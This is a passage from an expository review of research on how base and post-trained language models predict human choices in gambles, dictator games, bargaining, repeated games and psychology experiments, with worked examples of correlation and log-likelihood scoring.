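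The same researchers then trained Mistral 7B on examples of reasoning about long-term consequences. With 80 visible rounds, its cooperation rate rose by 15 to 79 percentage points in the four games, although the examples came from only one of them. The researchers chose the examples for their style of reasoning, not their final decision, but 98% ended in cooperation, so the model may partly have learned to cooperate rather than to think ahead.

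None of these comparisons included base models. In *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested seven families of small open models as base models, after imitation training, and after further training on preferences or rewards. Copies of each model played 200 rounds together. When the copies could see the last 40 rounds, both post-trained versions cooperated less on average than the base models in all six games that offered a choice between cooperating and not cooperating. In the public goods game, the base models contributed between 57% and 60% of the time, depending on the payoffs, and the final versions between 31% and 42%.

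This seems to contradict the idea that ordinary post-training makes models generous and only reasoning training makes them selfish. Most of the drop in contributions had occurred by the end of the imitation stage. The prompts told the players to pursue their long-run payoff, and post-training makes models better at following instructions, which might explain the drop. But the tuned models didn't follow that instruction especially well, since lower contributions also meant lower average earnings in the public goods game.

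The base models' higher rates may not reflect generosity either. In another game, a player could pay a fixed cost to benefit two others. The base models gave 54% of the time whether the total benefit was 2.4 times the cost or only 1.1 times, close to the 50% expected from random choice.

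## What models expect other people to choose

To learn what a model expects other people to choose, researchers have to ask it for forecasts, because its own choices don't show this. When asked, tuned models overestimated how often people maximize money in gambles and how much of it they give away in the dictator game.

### Predicting choices between gambles

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, used 9,831 problems from a collection of 13,006 in which people chose between two gambles. They excluded problems that hid some of the probabilities, as well as some others. At least 15 people answered each problem, five times each, and the collection records the share of answers for each gamble.

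The study tested five tuned models and no base models. The prompt described two gambling machines and asked which one a person would choose. In one version the model had to answer "A" or "B" immediately, and in the other it thought step by step first. The table shows how closely the models' predictions correlated with people's actual choices and with a rule of always choosing the machine with the higher expected value.

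| Model | People's choices, immediate answer | People's choices, after reasoning | Expected-value rule, immediate answer | Expected-value rule, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | not tested | 0.58 | not tested | 0.76 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.94 |

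After reasoning, GPT-4o expected people to follow the rule far more closely than they do. People's choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with it. Reasoning brought the forecasts somewhat closer to people's choices but much closer to the rule.

The immediate answers weren't especially rational. Liu and colleagues fitted 18 theories of choice to those from GPT-4 Turbo. In the best-fitting theory, the model usually predicted that people would choose roughly rationally but sometimes ignored the probabilities, as if every outcome were equally likely.

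The gap between 0.94 and 0.48 is somewhat exaggerated. After reasoning, each model gave a single "A" or "B" per problem, which can match a yes-or-no rule exactly. The human figures are shares that vary from problem to problem, so they couldn't match the rule exactly even if most people always followed it. But when the researchers asked for percentages instead, GPT-4o's correlation with the rule was still 0.85.

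GPT-4o also predicted that other people would make much the same choices it made itself. When the prompt asked for its own choice, its answers after reasoning had a correlation of 0.93 with the rule and 0.61 with people's choices.

A more serious problem is the prompt's statement that the person chose "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received". A model that takes this literally should calculate expected values. Choosing the option with the higher expected value isn't the best way to earn money under the payment scheme in the prompt, which gave players a bonus of 10% of their winnings and no penalty for a loss. Suppose the choice is between a certain $5 and an equal chance of winning $20 or losing $15. The gamble has the lower expected value, $2.50, but its average bonus is $1, compared with 50 cents for the certain prize.

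Changing the person's age or sex made little difference to GPT-4o's forecasts, but replacing the person with a monkey did change them. After reasoning, GPT-4o predicted that the monkey would follow the rule less closely than people would (0.87, compared with about 0.97). Its forecasts for the monkey were also closer to real human choices than its forecasts for people were (0.63, compared with about 0.54). The model could evidently forecast less rational behavior but didn't do so for people.

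### Working out what someone likes

Liu and colleagues also reversed the task, giving models a person's choice and asking what the person likes. They adapted a 2017 experiment by Jern, Lucas and Kemp, in which people saw 47 choices between bags of candy and ranked them by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked one particular candy.

An ideal observer can solve this problem with two steps. It first assumes that people usually, but not always, choose what they value more:

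probability of choosing a bag = exp(value of the bag) ÷ sum of exp(value) over all the bags

It then applies Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior probability of each possible taste by the chance that someone with that taste would make the observed choice, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

In an invented example, a black candy is equally likely to be worth 3 or 0 to someone, and every other candy is worth 1.

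| Observed choice | Chance of this choice if black is worth 3 | Chance if black is worth 0 | Probability that black is worth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, with no other bag available | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Black instead of one other candy | 88% | 27% | 77% |
| Black instead of two other candies | 73% | 12% | 86% |

Giving up more candy to get the black one is stronger evidence that someone likes it. Another version of the experiment used electric shocks instead of candy. Choosing one shock over two reveals little, because most people want fewer shocks.

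GPT-4 Turbo couldn't rank 47 choices at once, so the researchers had the models compare every pair and built a ranking from the results. With candy, GPT-4o's ranking after reasoning correlated 0.97 with the human ranking and about 0.95 with two versions of the ideal observer. The human ranking correlated 0.98 with both versions. With shocks, GPT-4o was again closer to people (0.87) than to either ideal observer (0.68 and 0.74). Weaker models and immediate answers did worse. When Llama 3 8B answered immediately about candy, its correlation with people was only 0.28.

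### A human theory of people

Liu and colleagues connect the two results using a finding from psychology that people expect others to be more rational than they really are. On this reading, the models have learned how people expect others to behave instead of how people behave. This could also explain why simulated people seem lifelike, since readers judge them by what they expect people to do.

The candy task supports this reading only weakly. An ideal observer has to assume that people tend to choose what they like, but a cautious person who turns down a gamble with a high average payoff is also choosing what they like. A model's answers about candy could therefore match people's perfectly even if the model did not predict that anyone would maximize expected value.

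Human predictions of other people's choices in the same gambles would be better evidence, but Liu and colleagues didn't collect any. They cite a 2006 study by Faro and Rottenstreich in which people predicted that others would be closer to risk-neutral than they really were. People therefore err in the same direction as GPT-4o, but their error may be much smaller.

If this reading is right, post-training may not be the only cause. Writers and editors remove mistakes from books and articles before a model is trained on them, as Liu and colleagues point out, so a base model may already overestimate how well people reason. Preference training could add to the error if raters reward answers that fit their own expectations of people. The researchers suggest that imitating human-written answers might instead bring a model closer to human behavior, and they propose training one model to match people's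 expectations and another to match their behavior.

Their experiment didn't include base models, so it can't show how much each stage contributed. Comparing base and tuned models as predictors, as Shapira and colleagues did with strategic games, can show this. The gamble forecasts show that training isn't the whole explanation, because the same GPT-4o model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.28 or 0.94 with the rule, depending on whether the prompt asked it to reason.

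### Expecting too much generosity

*A publicly available benchmark for assessing large language models' ability to predict* (Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol, 2025) tested whether chatbots could predict how people behave in the dictator game, in which one player decides how much money to give another. The researchers collected the instructions from 106 experiments in 12 countries and asked GPT-4, GPT-4o, Bard and Bing to predict what people had done. Bard and Bing failed to predict even the general pattern. GPT-4 and GPT-4o predicted the three main groups, people who keep everything, split evenly or give everything, but they overestimated altruism and underestimated self-interest.

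An earlier version of the study, *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest* (2023), has detailed results for GPT-4. The prompt contained an experiment's instructions and a question about how 1,000 people living in the country where it was run would choose. The average gift in the table comes from 94 standard dictator games, and the other rows come from the 41 games with full results.

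| | People | GPT-4's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Average gift | 30.6% | 42.4% |
| Keep everything | 34.7% | 22.3% |
| Give exactly half | 25.9% | 15.7% |
| Give everything | 8.5% | 21.6% |

GPT-4 expected about 13 more people in every hundred to give everything and about 12 fewer to keep everything. Those differences alone could account for the whole gap in the average gift. The figure for even splits is less certain, because the published version's summary no longer lists them among the outcomes the models underestimated.

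These forecasts were quite different from GPT-4's own choices. When Mei and colleagues had it play the game, it gave away exactly half every time, but it didn't predict that most people would do the same. GPT-4o's forecasts of gambles, by contrast, were nearly copies of its own choices.

GPT-4 also overestimated generosity in eight experiments where players could take money from the other person as well as give it. It correctly predicted that adding this option would lead fewer people to give, but it forecast an average gift of about 18%, whereas real players took about 17% on average.

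In six other experiments, players could give only all or nothing, and only the verb in the instructions changed. When the instructions called the generous choice "boosting" the other person, 5% of people chose it, while GPT-4 forecast 37%. When they called the selfish choice "stealing", 29% of people were generous, while GPT-4 forecast 55%. GPT-4 correctly predicted that people would be more reluctant to "steal", but it missed much of the effect of the other wordings.

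Capraro and colleagues suggest that either the training text or learning from human feedback could have made GPT-4 too optimistic, but they had no base model to compare it with. GPT-4's error didn't differ significantly between experiments published before and after 2021, so it didn't noticeably benefit from any results it may have seen in training.

A charity that relied on GPT-4's forecasts would expect too many donations, while a company that relied on GPT-4o's would underestimate how many customers choose a guaranteed prize over a gamble with a higher average payoff. GPT-4o overestimated both generosity and payoff maximizing, so it can't have been applying a single ideal of a payoff-maximizing person. It may predict that people calculate when a problem is about odds and are kind when it is about sharing, but nobody tested this by giving it both tasks in the same format.

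### Simulated people who avoid risk

Even in gambles, models don't always overestimate how closely people maximize expected value. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) took lottery choices from surveys in Sydney, Hong Kong, Dhaka and Nanjing. They gave GPT-4o and o1-mini each participant's age, gender, education, income and city, and had the models answer as that person. The models were role-playing rather than forecasting, but the researchers used their answers to predict what each person had chosen.

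They summarized the choices with a number *r* in the formula

value of receiving x = x^(1 − r) ÷ (1 − r)

A person with r = 0 maximizes expected value, and a higher *r* means a stronger dislike of risk.

| City | Participants | r, people | r, GPT-4o | r, o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 64 | 0.42 | 1.39 | 0.64 |
| Hong Kong | 997 | 0.77 | 1.62 | 0.51 |
| Dhaka | 101 | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
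| Nanjing | 145 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

One of the Sydney lotteries paid either 0.5 or 20 with equal chances, an average of 10.25. By the formula, someone with the average *r* of the real participants would value it the same as a guaranteed 7.3. For GPT-4o's simulated participants, the equivalent guaranteed amount is about 1.7. GPT-4o's choices were more cautious than people's in all four cities, although the prompts included instructions to compare expected values.

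Song and colleagues conclude that both models were generally more risk-averse than people, but in Hong Kong, o1-mini was less so. It was also closer than GPT-4o to maximizing expected value in every city, though the difference in Dhaka could be due to chance. This fits Liu and colleagues' results. Song and colleagues asked for choices without explanations, so GPT-4o probably answered without calculating, whereas o1-mini is a reasoning model.

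When the researchers prompted the models in Chinese, which was closer to the everyday language of the participants in Hong Kong and Nanjing, both models' estimates for those cities moved further from the real values. GPT-4o's estimate for Nanjing changed most, with *r* rising from 0.36 to 0.95, compared with 0.13 for people. This shift suggests that GPT-4o's estimates weren't based on stable information about how people in Nanjing gamble.

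The type of question also affects how rational models are when they answer for themselves. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that more advanced models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences but often gave rational answers to questions about beliefs.

### Rewarding accurate forecasts

A model's answers may leave out information that would help predict what people choose. In *Language Models Trained to Do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) had a tuned Llama 3 70B choose between gambles from the collection that Liu and colleagues used. The model's choices explained 14.2% of the variation in human choices. A simple statistical formula fitted to its internal representations, the numbers it computes while reading a problem, explained 66.2%.

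The formula learned from human choices how to use those numbers, so this result doesn't mean that Llama had a better forecast and failed to give it. By the same method, a tiny model trained only on arithmetic equations explained 70.8%. These representations seem to contain the information needed for a good forecast, such as each gamble's expected value.

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to use such ingredients. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, trained Qwen2.5 7B, a tuned model, on about 13,000 problems from the same collection. For each problem, the model wrote 12 separate explanations, each ending in a forecast of the percentage of people who would choose each gamble. The main reward was

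1 − |forecast share − actual share|

so a forecast of 60% earned 0.9 if the true figure was 70%. Training made the model more likely to produce explanations and forecasts that scored above the average of the 12.

The model's mean squared error on 1,462 problems it hadn't seen in training fell from 0.0694 to 0.0148. The square root, a measure of its typical error, fell from about 26 percentage points to 12. Ordinary fine-tuning, which taught the model to state the human percentages without reasoning, did equally well with much less computing, reaching a mean squared error of 0.0144.

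Even before this training, Qwen did better than might be expected from the results of Liu and colleagues, where GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o had squared errors of 0.120 and 0.128 when they forecast percentages after reasoning. The two studies used different selections of problems, but the prompts may explain part of the gap. Qwen's prompt asked it to answer as a psychological theorist and didn't say that people were trying to maximize their money.

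The written reasoning affected the trained model's forecasts. Zhu and colleagues swapped the reasoning of the trained and original models. The original model's error fell to 0.0212 with the trained model's reasoning, and the trained model's error rose to 0.0695 with the original model's. The trained model still calculated expected values, but it also often mentioned risk aversion, fear of losses and the appeal of a guaranteed prize.

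The researchers then replaced the human choices with those of an imaginary agent that always maximizes expected value. The same training now produced reasoning that focused mainly on expected value. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't necessarily make a model's picture of people more rational, because the effect depends on which answers are rewarded.

The method worked poorly on the smaller Gemma 2 2B, whose error was 0.0526 after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.0162 after ordinary fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues think the likely reason is that its explanations rarely or never calculated and compared expected values. A model may need to work out the ideal choice before it can predict how people will depart from it. The study covered only gambles, so it's unknown whether a model trained this way would also stop predicting that strangers will give away so much of their money.

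## Base and tuned models predicting moves in strategic games

None of the forecasts of gambles and gifts came from base models, so they couldn't show whether post-training caused the errors. Shapira and colleagues compared base and tuned models on strategic games, in which a player's best move depends on what the other player does. They tested how well 120 pairs of models, each with a base model and a tuned model from the same developer, predicted 10,050 human decisions. The base model did better in 213 of 235 comparisons when people played several rounds against the same opponent, but the tuned model usually did better when people made a single decision.

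### Four kinds of game

The decisions came from four kinds of game:

- **Bargaining (1,788 decisions):** Alice and Bob take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money, from $100 to $1 million. The money loses value every round, often faster for one player than for the other. If they never agree, both get nothing. The participant accepts or rejects each offer.
- **Persuasion (3,180 decisions):** A seller sends a buyer a message about a product that may be good or bad, and the buyer decides whether to buy it at a fixed price. The seller profits from every sale, so there is a temptation to praise bad products. The participant is the buyer, and the game lasts 20 rounds.
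- **Negotiation (1,182 decisions):** A buyer and a seller take turns naming a price for one item, which they may value differently. The participant can accept the price, reject it, or deal with an outsider called John, which ends the game without a gain.
- **Repeated matrix games (3,900 decisions):** In each of two games, 195 people play ten rounds. One is the prisoner's dilemma. The other is the *battle of the sexes*, in which both players want to choose the same option but each prefers a different one.

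All the opponents were language models or strategies taken from one. In the first three games, the opponent had an ordinary name such as Alice, and nobody told the participants it was a machine. In the matrix games, participants knew they might face a person or a machine. The participants' decisions were real, but a human opponent might have bluffed or retaliated differently and so drawn different responses.

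### From two words to a correlation

Each prompt described the rules, the participant's role and everything that had happened so far, then ended with an unfinished line that called for a decision. Shapira and colleagues read the probabilities the model assigned to "accept" and "reject" as the next word, ignoring all other words, rather than having it write a reply.

If a model gives "accept" a probability of 54%, "reject" 36% and everything else 10%, its predicted chance of acceptance is 0.54 ÷ (0.54 + 0.36) = 0.60. Negotiation had a third possible word, for dealing with John, which the researchers counted as a refusal.

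They then measured the correlation between each model's predictions and people's decisions, counting an acceptance as 1 and a refusal as 0. In each pair, the model with the higher correlation won. The table shows how this works for four invented decisions and four invented models.

| | Person | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer 1 | Accepts (1) | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
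| Offer 2 | Rejects (0) | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Offer 3 | Accepts (1) | 0.70 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Offer 4 | Rejects (0) | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Correlation | | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.59 | −0.71 |

Model B's predictions are all 0.25 higher than model A's. They average 85% acceptance when people really accept half of the offers, yet model B has the same correlation as model A. Model D's average prediction is exactly right, but its correlation is negative because it gives higher probabilities to the offers that people reject. Correlation therefore shows whether a model gives higher probabilities to more acceptable offers, but not whether its predictions are too high overall.

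Model C sharpens model A by raising the probabilities of accepting and rejecting to the tenth power and rescaling them. It ranks the offers in the same order as model A but has a lower correlation. So a tuned model could do worse in some comparisons just because it is too confident.

### Base models in the longer games

The base models won clearly in all four kinds of game.

| Game | Base model wins | Tuned model wins |
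|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| Total | 213 | 22 |

The gap between base and tuned versions was sometimes large. Predictions from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B correlated with people's decisions at 0.45 in bargaining, 0.35 in negotiation and 0.41 in the matrix games. The tuned version's correlations were −0.03, −0.02 and −0.15. In persuasion, the two versions were almost equal.

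Even the best base models predicted moves only moderately well, and no model reached a correlation of 0.5 in bargaining, persuasion or negotiation. This is partly because single decisions are hard to predict. A person who accepts a certain kind of offer 60% of the time will still sometimes refuse it.

The gap grew with model size. In bargaining, the median difference between the two correlations was 0.22 for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters and 0.36 for those with at least 14 billion. It rose from 0.35 to 0.43 in negotiation and from 0.04 to 0.11 in the matrix games.

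In the persuasion games, the base models' lead was larger when the seller knew the quality of the product (29 wins to 2) than when the seller didn't (32 to 14). A seller who praises a product they know is bad is lying, and buyers who find out may stop trusting the seller. The base models may have been better at predicting this kind of reaction.

### Changing the prompt

In the main comparison, the base models received plain text and the tuned models received the same text inside the markup that chatbots normally use. This difference could have produced the base models' lead, so Shapira and colleagues repeated the test with both kinds of model in the same format. The base models won five times as often as the tuned ones when both received plain text, and 5.3 times as often when both received chat markup, which the base models had never been trained on.

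The standard prompt placed the model in the participant's role, which a tuned model might have taken as a request for its own choice rather than a prediction. The researchers therefore tried other instructions for bargaining and negotiation, including one that asked the model to predict what a participant had decided.

| Instruction | Base model wins | Tuned model wins |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 101 | 5 |
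| Predict what a participant decided | 105 | 3 |
| Answer as someone with no experience | 104 | 5 |
| Answer as someone who values fairness | 98 | 4 |
| Answer as someone who maximizes personal gain | 100 | 6 |
| Answer from gut feeling | 102 | 4 |

Asking the tuned models for a prediction didn't help them, so confusion between choosing and predicting can't explain why they did worse than the base models. The persona results are harder to interpret because a correlation doesn't show whether the average prediction improved. If a tuned model expected everyone to be generous, telling it to be selfish might have corrected that average.

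Base models, however, need carefully formatted prompts to predict moves. When the researchers replaced the structured ending of the prompt with a simple cue such as "Answer:", the probability that base models gave to the decision words fell from about 90% to below 10%.

### Single decisions

Shapira and colleagues also tested the models on two collections of single decisions. One contained about 93,000 choices in 2,416 *one-shot games*, which last one round. Each player had two options. The other contained 1,001 pairs of lotteries, and about 30 people chose between the lotteries in each pair. For both collections, the researchers compared the models' predictions with the share of people who chose each option.

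The table gives these results along with separate counts for the first and later rounds of the longer games.

| Decision | Base model wins | Tuned model wins |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |
| Bargaining, first round | 32 | 61 |
| Bargaining, later rounds | 82 | 4 |
| Negotiation, first round | 33 | 39 |
| Negotiation, later rounds | 56 | 1 |
| Persuasion, first round | 23 | 30 |
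| Persuasion, later rounds | 31 | 8 |

The first rounds provide the fairest comparison because they have the same rules and data source as later rounds. The tuned models' first-round lead is clear only in bargaining, and their leads in negotiation and persuasion could easily be due to chance. Still, the base models had no lead in the first round of any of these games and a large lead in later rounds.

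The lottery result depends on the family of models. Alibaba's Qwen models make up 32 of the 120 pairs, more than any other family. According to the published correlations, the base model did better than the tuned one in 19 of the 29 Qwen pairs that passed the researchers' filters. In most other families, the tuned model did better, often by a wide margin. For Llama 3.1 8B, tuning raised the correlation from 0.19 to 0.67.

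The one-shot result has a more serious problem. The researchers dropped any pair in which neither model reached a correlation of 0.3, and report that 71 pairs remained. But in the paper's appendix, no model's correlation on the one-shot games is above 0.16, so no pair should have remained. The appendix figures may come from a different version of the calculation, for example one that didn't average over the two orders in which the options appeared. This discrepancy makes the one-shot result less certain than the others.

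A tuned model can also outperform a base model without predicting people well. *Training Large Language Models on Human Strategic Behavior* (2026), a Princeton senior thesis, tested twelve models on more than 2,400 games of the same kind. Larger models generally did better, but none did as well as a traditional formula from behavioral game theory. The formula assumes that people think only a few steps ahead about what others will do and sometimes make mistakes, especially when a mistake lowers their payoff only slightly.

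### How far to trust the counts

With 120 pairs and four kinds of game, there were 480 possible comparisons. Shapira and colleagues excluded 245 of them, either because one of the models gave the decision words less than 80% of its probability on average or because neither model reached a correlation of 0.3. The base models still led without these filters, winning 380 comparisons and losing 100, but the filters raised their lead from about 4 to 1 to about 10 to 1. Negotiation lost the most pairs, with only 26 of the 120 remaining.

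The significance tests treat every pair as independent, but some pairs share a model, and models from the same family resemble each other, so this exaggerates how certain the result is. Base models still led across families, winning all 17 comparisons for Llama, 28 of 30 for Gemma and 82 of 97 for Qwen. The results were closer for DeepSeek (8 to 4) and SmolLM (5 to 3).

One pair of models consists of version 0.1 of the Mistral 7B base model and version 0.2 of the tuned model, so the two may differ in more than their post-training.

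All the models tested are open-weight, and the largest has 72 billion parameters. Outside researchers can't repeat the test on the leading chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google because those companies don't release the base versions. The gap grew with model size, so there is no sign that it would disappear in larger models, but this is an extrapolation.

The decisions were also limited to two or three options, so the results don't show which kind of model would better predict an amount, such as how much someone gives away in the dictator game. Chatbots' excessive generosity is best documented for such amounts.

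Perhaps the most important limit is that the tuned models had to answer immediately, without reasoning first or writing out percentages. Reasoning first considerably changed GPT-4o's forecasts of gambles, and writing out percentages made most general-purpose models in BehaviorBench more accurate. Base models give better next-word probabilities in these games, but a tuned model might still give a better forecast if a researcher asked for one in words.

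### Did tuning damage the models?

Many of the tuned models that did worse than their base versions elsewhere did better at predicting people's choices in lotteries and in the first round of bargaining. Training a model on new material can make it forget some of what it learned before, but if post-training had made the models worse at predicting people in general, the tuned versions should have lost everywhere. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the tuned models still have the relevant knowledge and that post-training changed which behavior they express.

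The tuned models' wins are good evidence against a general loss of ability, but post-training could have weakened their ability to continue the pattern in a player's earlier choices. A base model continues documents, and the record of a game is a document containing such a pattern. The first round has no earlier choices to draw on, so this weakness would produce the same reversal even if the tuned models had no tendency to idealize people.

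Repeating a person's earlier choices can't be the whole explanation in bargaining or negotiation. Accepting an offer ends those games, so every earlier decision in the record is a refusal. The number of refusals may still help with prediction, since someone who has turned down five offers is probably more stubborn than someone who has turned down one. Shapira and colleagues leave open whether the base models are better at using the history, understanding the opponent, or handling unfamiliar sequences of events.

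In *Coopshift*, post-training made models' own moves more sensitive to a long record of play. Liu and colleagues compared games in which they gave models the last two rounds with games in which they gave them the last forty. The longer record lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point on average for base models, 8 points after imitation training and 11 points after further training. However, using a record to choose a move is different from using it to predict another player's move.

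Overconfidence, which model C in the invented example illustrates, is another possible cause, but it would also have hurt the tuned models in single decisions, where they did well. It also doesn't obviously explain the many negative correlations in bargaining. The tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B had a correlation of −0.27, so on average it rated offers that people refused as more likely to be accepted than offers that people accepted. Binz and colleagues likewise found, in a much broader set of experiments, that more predictable answers couldn't fully explain why tuned models matched people less well.

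Shapira and colleagues explain their result by the reward formula, under which training makes approved answers more likely and others, such as retaliation, less likely. They can't confirm this by comparing the base model with the finished one, because the comparison covers every stage of training between the two. In *Coopshift*, about 70% of the extra sensitivity to history appeared by the end of the imitation stage, before any training on preferences or rewards. If the same is true of predictions, human raters' approval may not be the main cause.

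### Two meanings of "normative"

Shapira and colleagues call the tuned models' bias "normative", but they use the word for two different ideals. When they explain how the bias arises, they mean behavior that raters approve of, but when they measure it in the one-shot games, they mean the Nash equilibrium.

In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, a model could move toward one of these ideals only by moving away from the other, because both players defect in equilibrium but raters would presumably approve of cooperating.

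They can also conflict in bargaining. The game comes from a model by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, in which the player who can better afford to wait gets more. If there is no limit on the number of rounds, the equilibrium share for the player making the first offer is

(1 − r) ÷ (1 − p × r)

where p is the fraction of its value that money keeps each round for the player making the offer, and r is the fraction it keeps for the player responding.

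Suppose Alice makes the first offer, and money keeps 95% of its value each round for her and 80% for Bob. Both rates occur in the study. Alice's equilibrium share is 0.20 ÷ (1 − 0.76), or about 83%, which leaves 17% for Bob. If Bob refused, he could make the next offer and keep about 21%, but the delay would reduce its value to 0.80 × 21%, or about 17%, so he gains nothing by refusing. A payoff-maximizing Bob accepts $17 out of $100, but many people would call the offer unfair, and some would reject it.

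Shapira and colleagues calculated equilibria only for the one-shot games. In those games, the tuned models' predictions had an average correlation of 0.41 with the equilibrium, compared with 0.28 for the base models, and the tuned model was closer to the equilibrium in 59 of 76 pairs. They regard this as a sign of normative bias.

The figures are weaker evidence of bias than they seem. People's choices had a correlation of 0.62 with the equilibrium, so any model that gets better at predicting those choices will probably move closer to the equilibrium too. The tuned models' predictions also followed the equilibrium less closely than people's choices did, so the figures don't show that the models overestimated how strategic people are.

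*Training Large Language Models on Human Strategic Behavior* reports that training four tuned models on human choices made them better at predicting people. The training also brought the models' own choices closer to the Nash equilibrium, although nobody had trained them to play it.

A third of the games have several equilibria, and for these the equilibrium is an especially odd ideal. In the battle of the sexes, for example, matching on either option is an equilibrium. To get a single prediction, the researchers used the *mixed equilibrium*, in which both players choose at random with fixed probabilities. Suppose matching on your own favorite pays you $2, matching on the other player's favorite pays $1, and failing to match pays nothing. In the mixed equilibrium, each player chooses their own favorite two-thirds of the time. Going along with the other player then earns an average of 2/3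 × $1, and insisting on your own favorite earns 1/3 × $2, so neither choice is better. But the players fail to match in five out of nine games on average, and a rater seems very unlikely to approve of that.

The tuned models beat the base models in all 12 types of one-shot game, including the prisoner's dilemma, where they won 57 to 14. If post-training had mainly taught them to expect kindness, they should have done badly in the prisoner's dilemma, because many people defect. The one-shot results fit better with the idea that tuned models have a better grasp of simple, familiar problems. Shapira and colleagues mention the related possibility that these games are common in training text and post-training reinforces the textbook answers.

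### Too much trust or too little?

The published results don't show which way the tuned models were wrong in the longer games. Shapira and colleagues report correlations and numbers of wins, but not how often each model predicted that people would accept, buy or cooperate. The tuned models may have predicted too much cooperation, too little, or the right amount at the wrong times. Overestimating cooperation by the same amount every time can't explain their losses, because a constant shift leaves the correlation unchanged. One plausible interpretation is that the tuned models predicted the behavior people endorse, but the researchers didn't measure this directly.

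The way tuned models play suggests that their predictions could even err toward too little cooperation. In the *Coopshift* game where a player can pay to benefit two others, the final versions paid about 10% of the time when they could see forty past rounds, compared with slightly more than half for the base models. A model that predicted people would play as it does would badly underestimate how often they pay. But GPT-4's forecasts for the dictator game showed that models don't always predict that others will make the same choices they do.

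A later experiment did measure the direction of the error. In *Words or Deeds?* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), 42 students at a Chinese university played games similar to the prisoner's dilemma with five versions of GPT-4o, each with a different personality. Every game had six rounds, and the players could talk before each decision. Eight tuned open-weight models then predicted whether the students would cooperate, with the predictions again taken from the models' probabilities for the next word.

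The predicted rate of cooperation was on average within 0.1 percentage points of the real one, so the models didn't generally overestimate how cooperative the students were. But they did overestimate how often students would keep their promises. Almost all the decisions that students announced in advance were to cooperate, and students defected after more than a quarter of those promises.

| | Without the current conversation | With the current conversation |
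|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions when students did what they had announced | 76% | 95% |
| Correct predictions when students did something else | 65% | 17% |
| All rounds with an announced decision | 73% | 74% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, because the improvement on kept promises canceled out the mistakes on broken ones. The error was clearest when students announced a choice they hadn't yet made in that game. The models gave them a 13% chance of following through when the conversation was left out and a 69% chance when it was included. The students followed through 40% of the time.

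The models' predictions also varied too little between opponents. Students cooperated in 70.6% of rounds with the agreeable version of GPT-4o and 54.5% with the extraverted one. The models predicted 64.5% and 63.1%, even when given all the earlier moves and conversations. This resembles the weakness that Shapira and colleagues found, because a model that treats all opponents alike will fail to predict reactions to a particular opponent's behavior.

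Taking people at their word fits the ideal of an honest person better than the ideal of a payoff maximizer, who would break a promise whenever that earned more. But Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment by Chen and Houser in which human observers also overestimated how often people keep promises. The models could have learned this expectation from human text. Zhang and colleagues tested no base models, so their study can't show whether post-training contributed. They also cite work by Gonzalez-Fernandez, Lu and Normann on one-shot games, in which GPT-5 predicted people's choices from their conversations more accurately than human forecasters did, but was much less accurate when people defected than when they cooperated.

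Zhang and colleagues corrected much of the models' excessive trust by adding to the prompt a list of what each student had announced in earlier rounds and what the student then did. With this list, the predicted chance that students would follow through on announcements that went against their earlier choices fell from 69% to 40%, the same as the real rate. The earlier conversations alone had lowered it only to 60%, so the models made much better use of the students' records when each announcement was already matched with its outcome.

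## Base and tuned models across hundreds of psychology experiments

Results from strategic games might not hold for other kinds of behavior, such as performance on memory tests or moral judgments. Binz and colleagues compared pairs of base and tuned models on hundreds of varied psychology experiments. In almost every pair, the base model predicted people's responses better than the tuned one, though usually by a small margin.

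### One participant's transcript

The comparison uses the Psych-201 dataset, which contains 25,906,599 responses from 208,021 people. Binz and colleagues put out a call on social media, and other researchers sent in data from experiments on topics such as learning from rewards, word associations, public goods games and phishing emails. Each entry is a plain-text transcript of one person's whole session, including the instructions, everything the person saw and every response.

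In one experiment, participants pressed E if a word existed in English and R if it didn't. The published example shows five of one person's responses:

| Word shown | Real word? | Key pressed |
|---|---|---|
| descentmajor | No | R |
| bunkpunk | No | R |
| seaplane | Yes | R |
| bloodshed | Yes | E |
| westscheme | No | R |

The participant was wrong about "seaplane". To predict this person well, a model has to allow for some mistakes, even if it can produce the correct answer.

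For each response, the researchers gave the model the transcript up to that point and read the probability it assigned to what the person did next. The model could therefore use the person's earlier responses, including mistakes.

### Scoring the predictions

The score is the *negative log-likelihood*. It takes the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual response, reverses the sign and averages the results. Lower scores are better. Suppose that one invented model gives the correct key a probability of 90% for all five words and another gives it 99%:

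90% model: (4 × −ln 0.90 − ln 0.10) ÷ 5 = (0.42 + 2.30) ÷ 5 ≈ 0.54

99% model: (4 × −ln 0.99 − ln 0.01) ÷ 5 = (0.04 + 4.61) ÷ 5 ≈ 0.93

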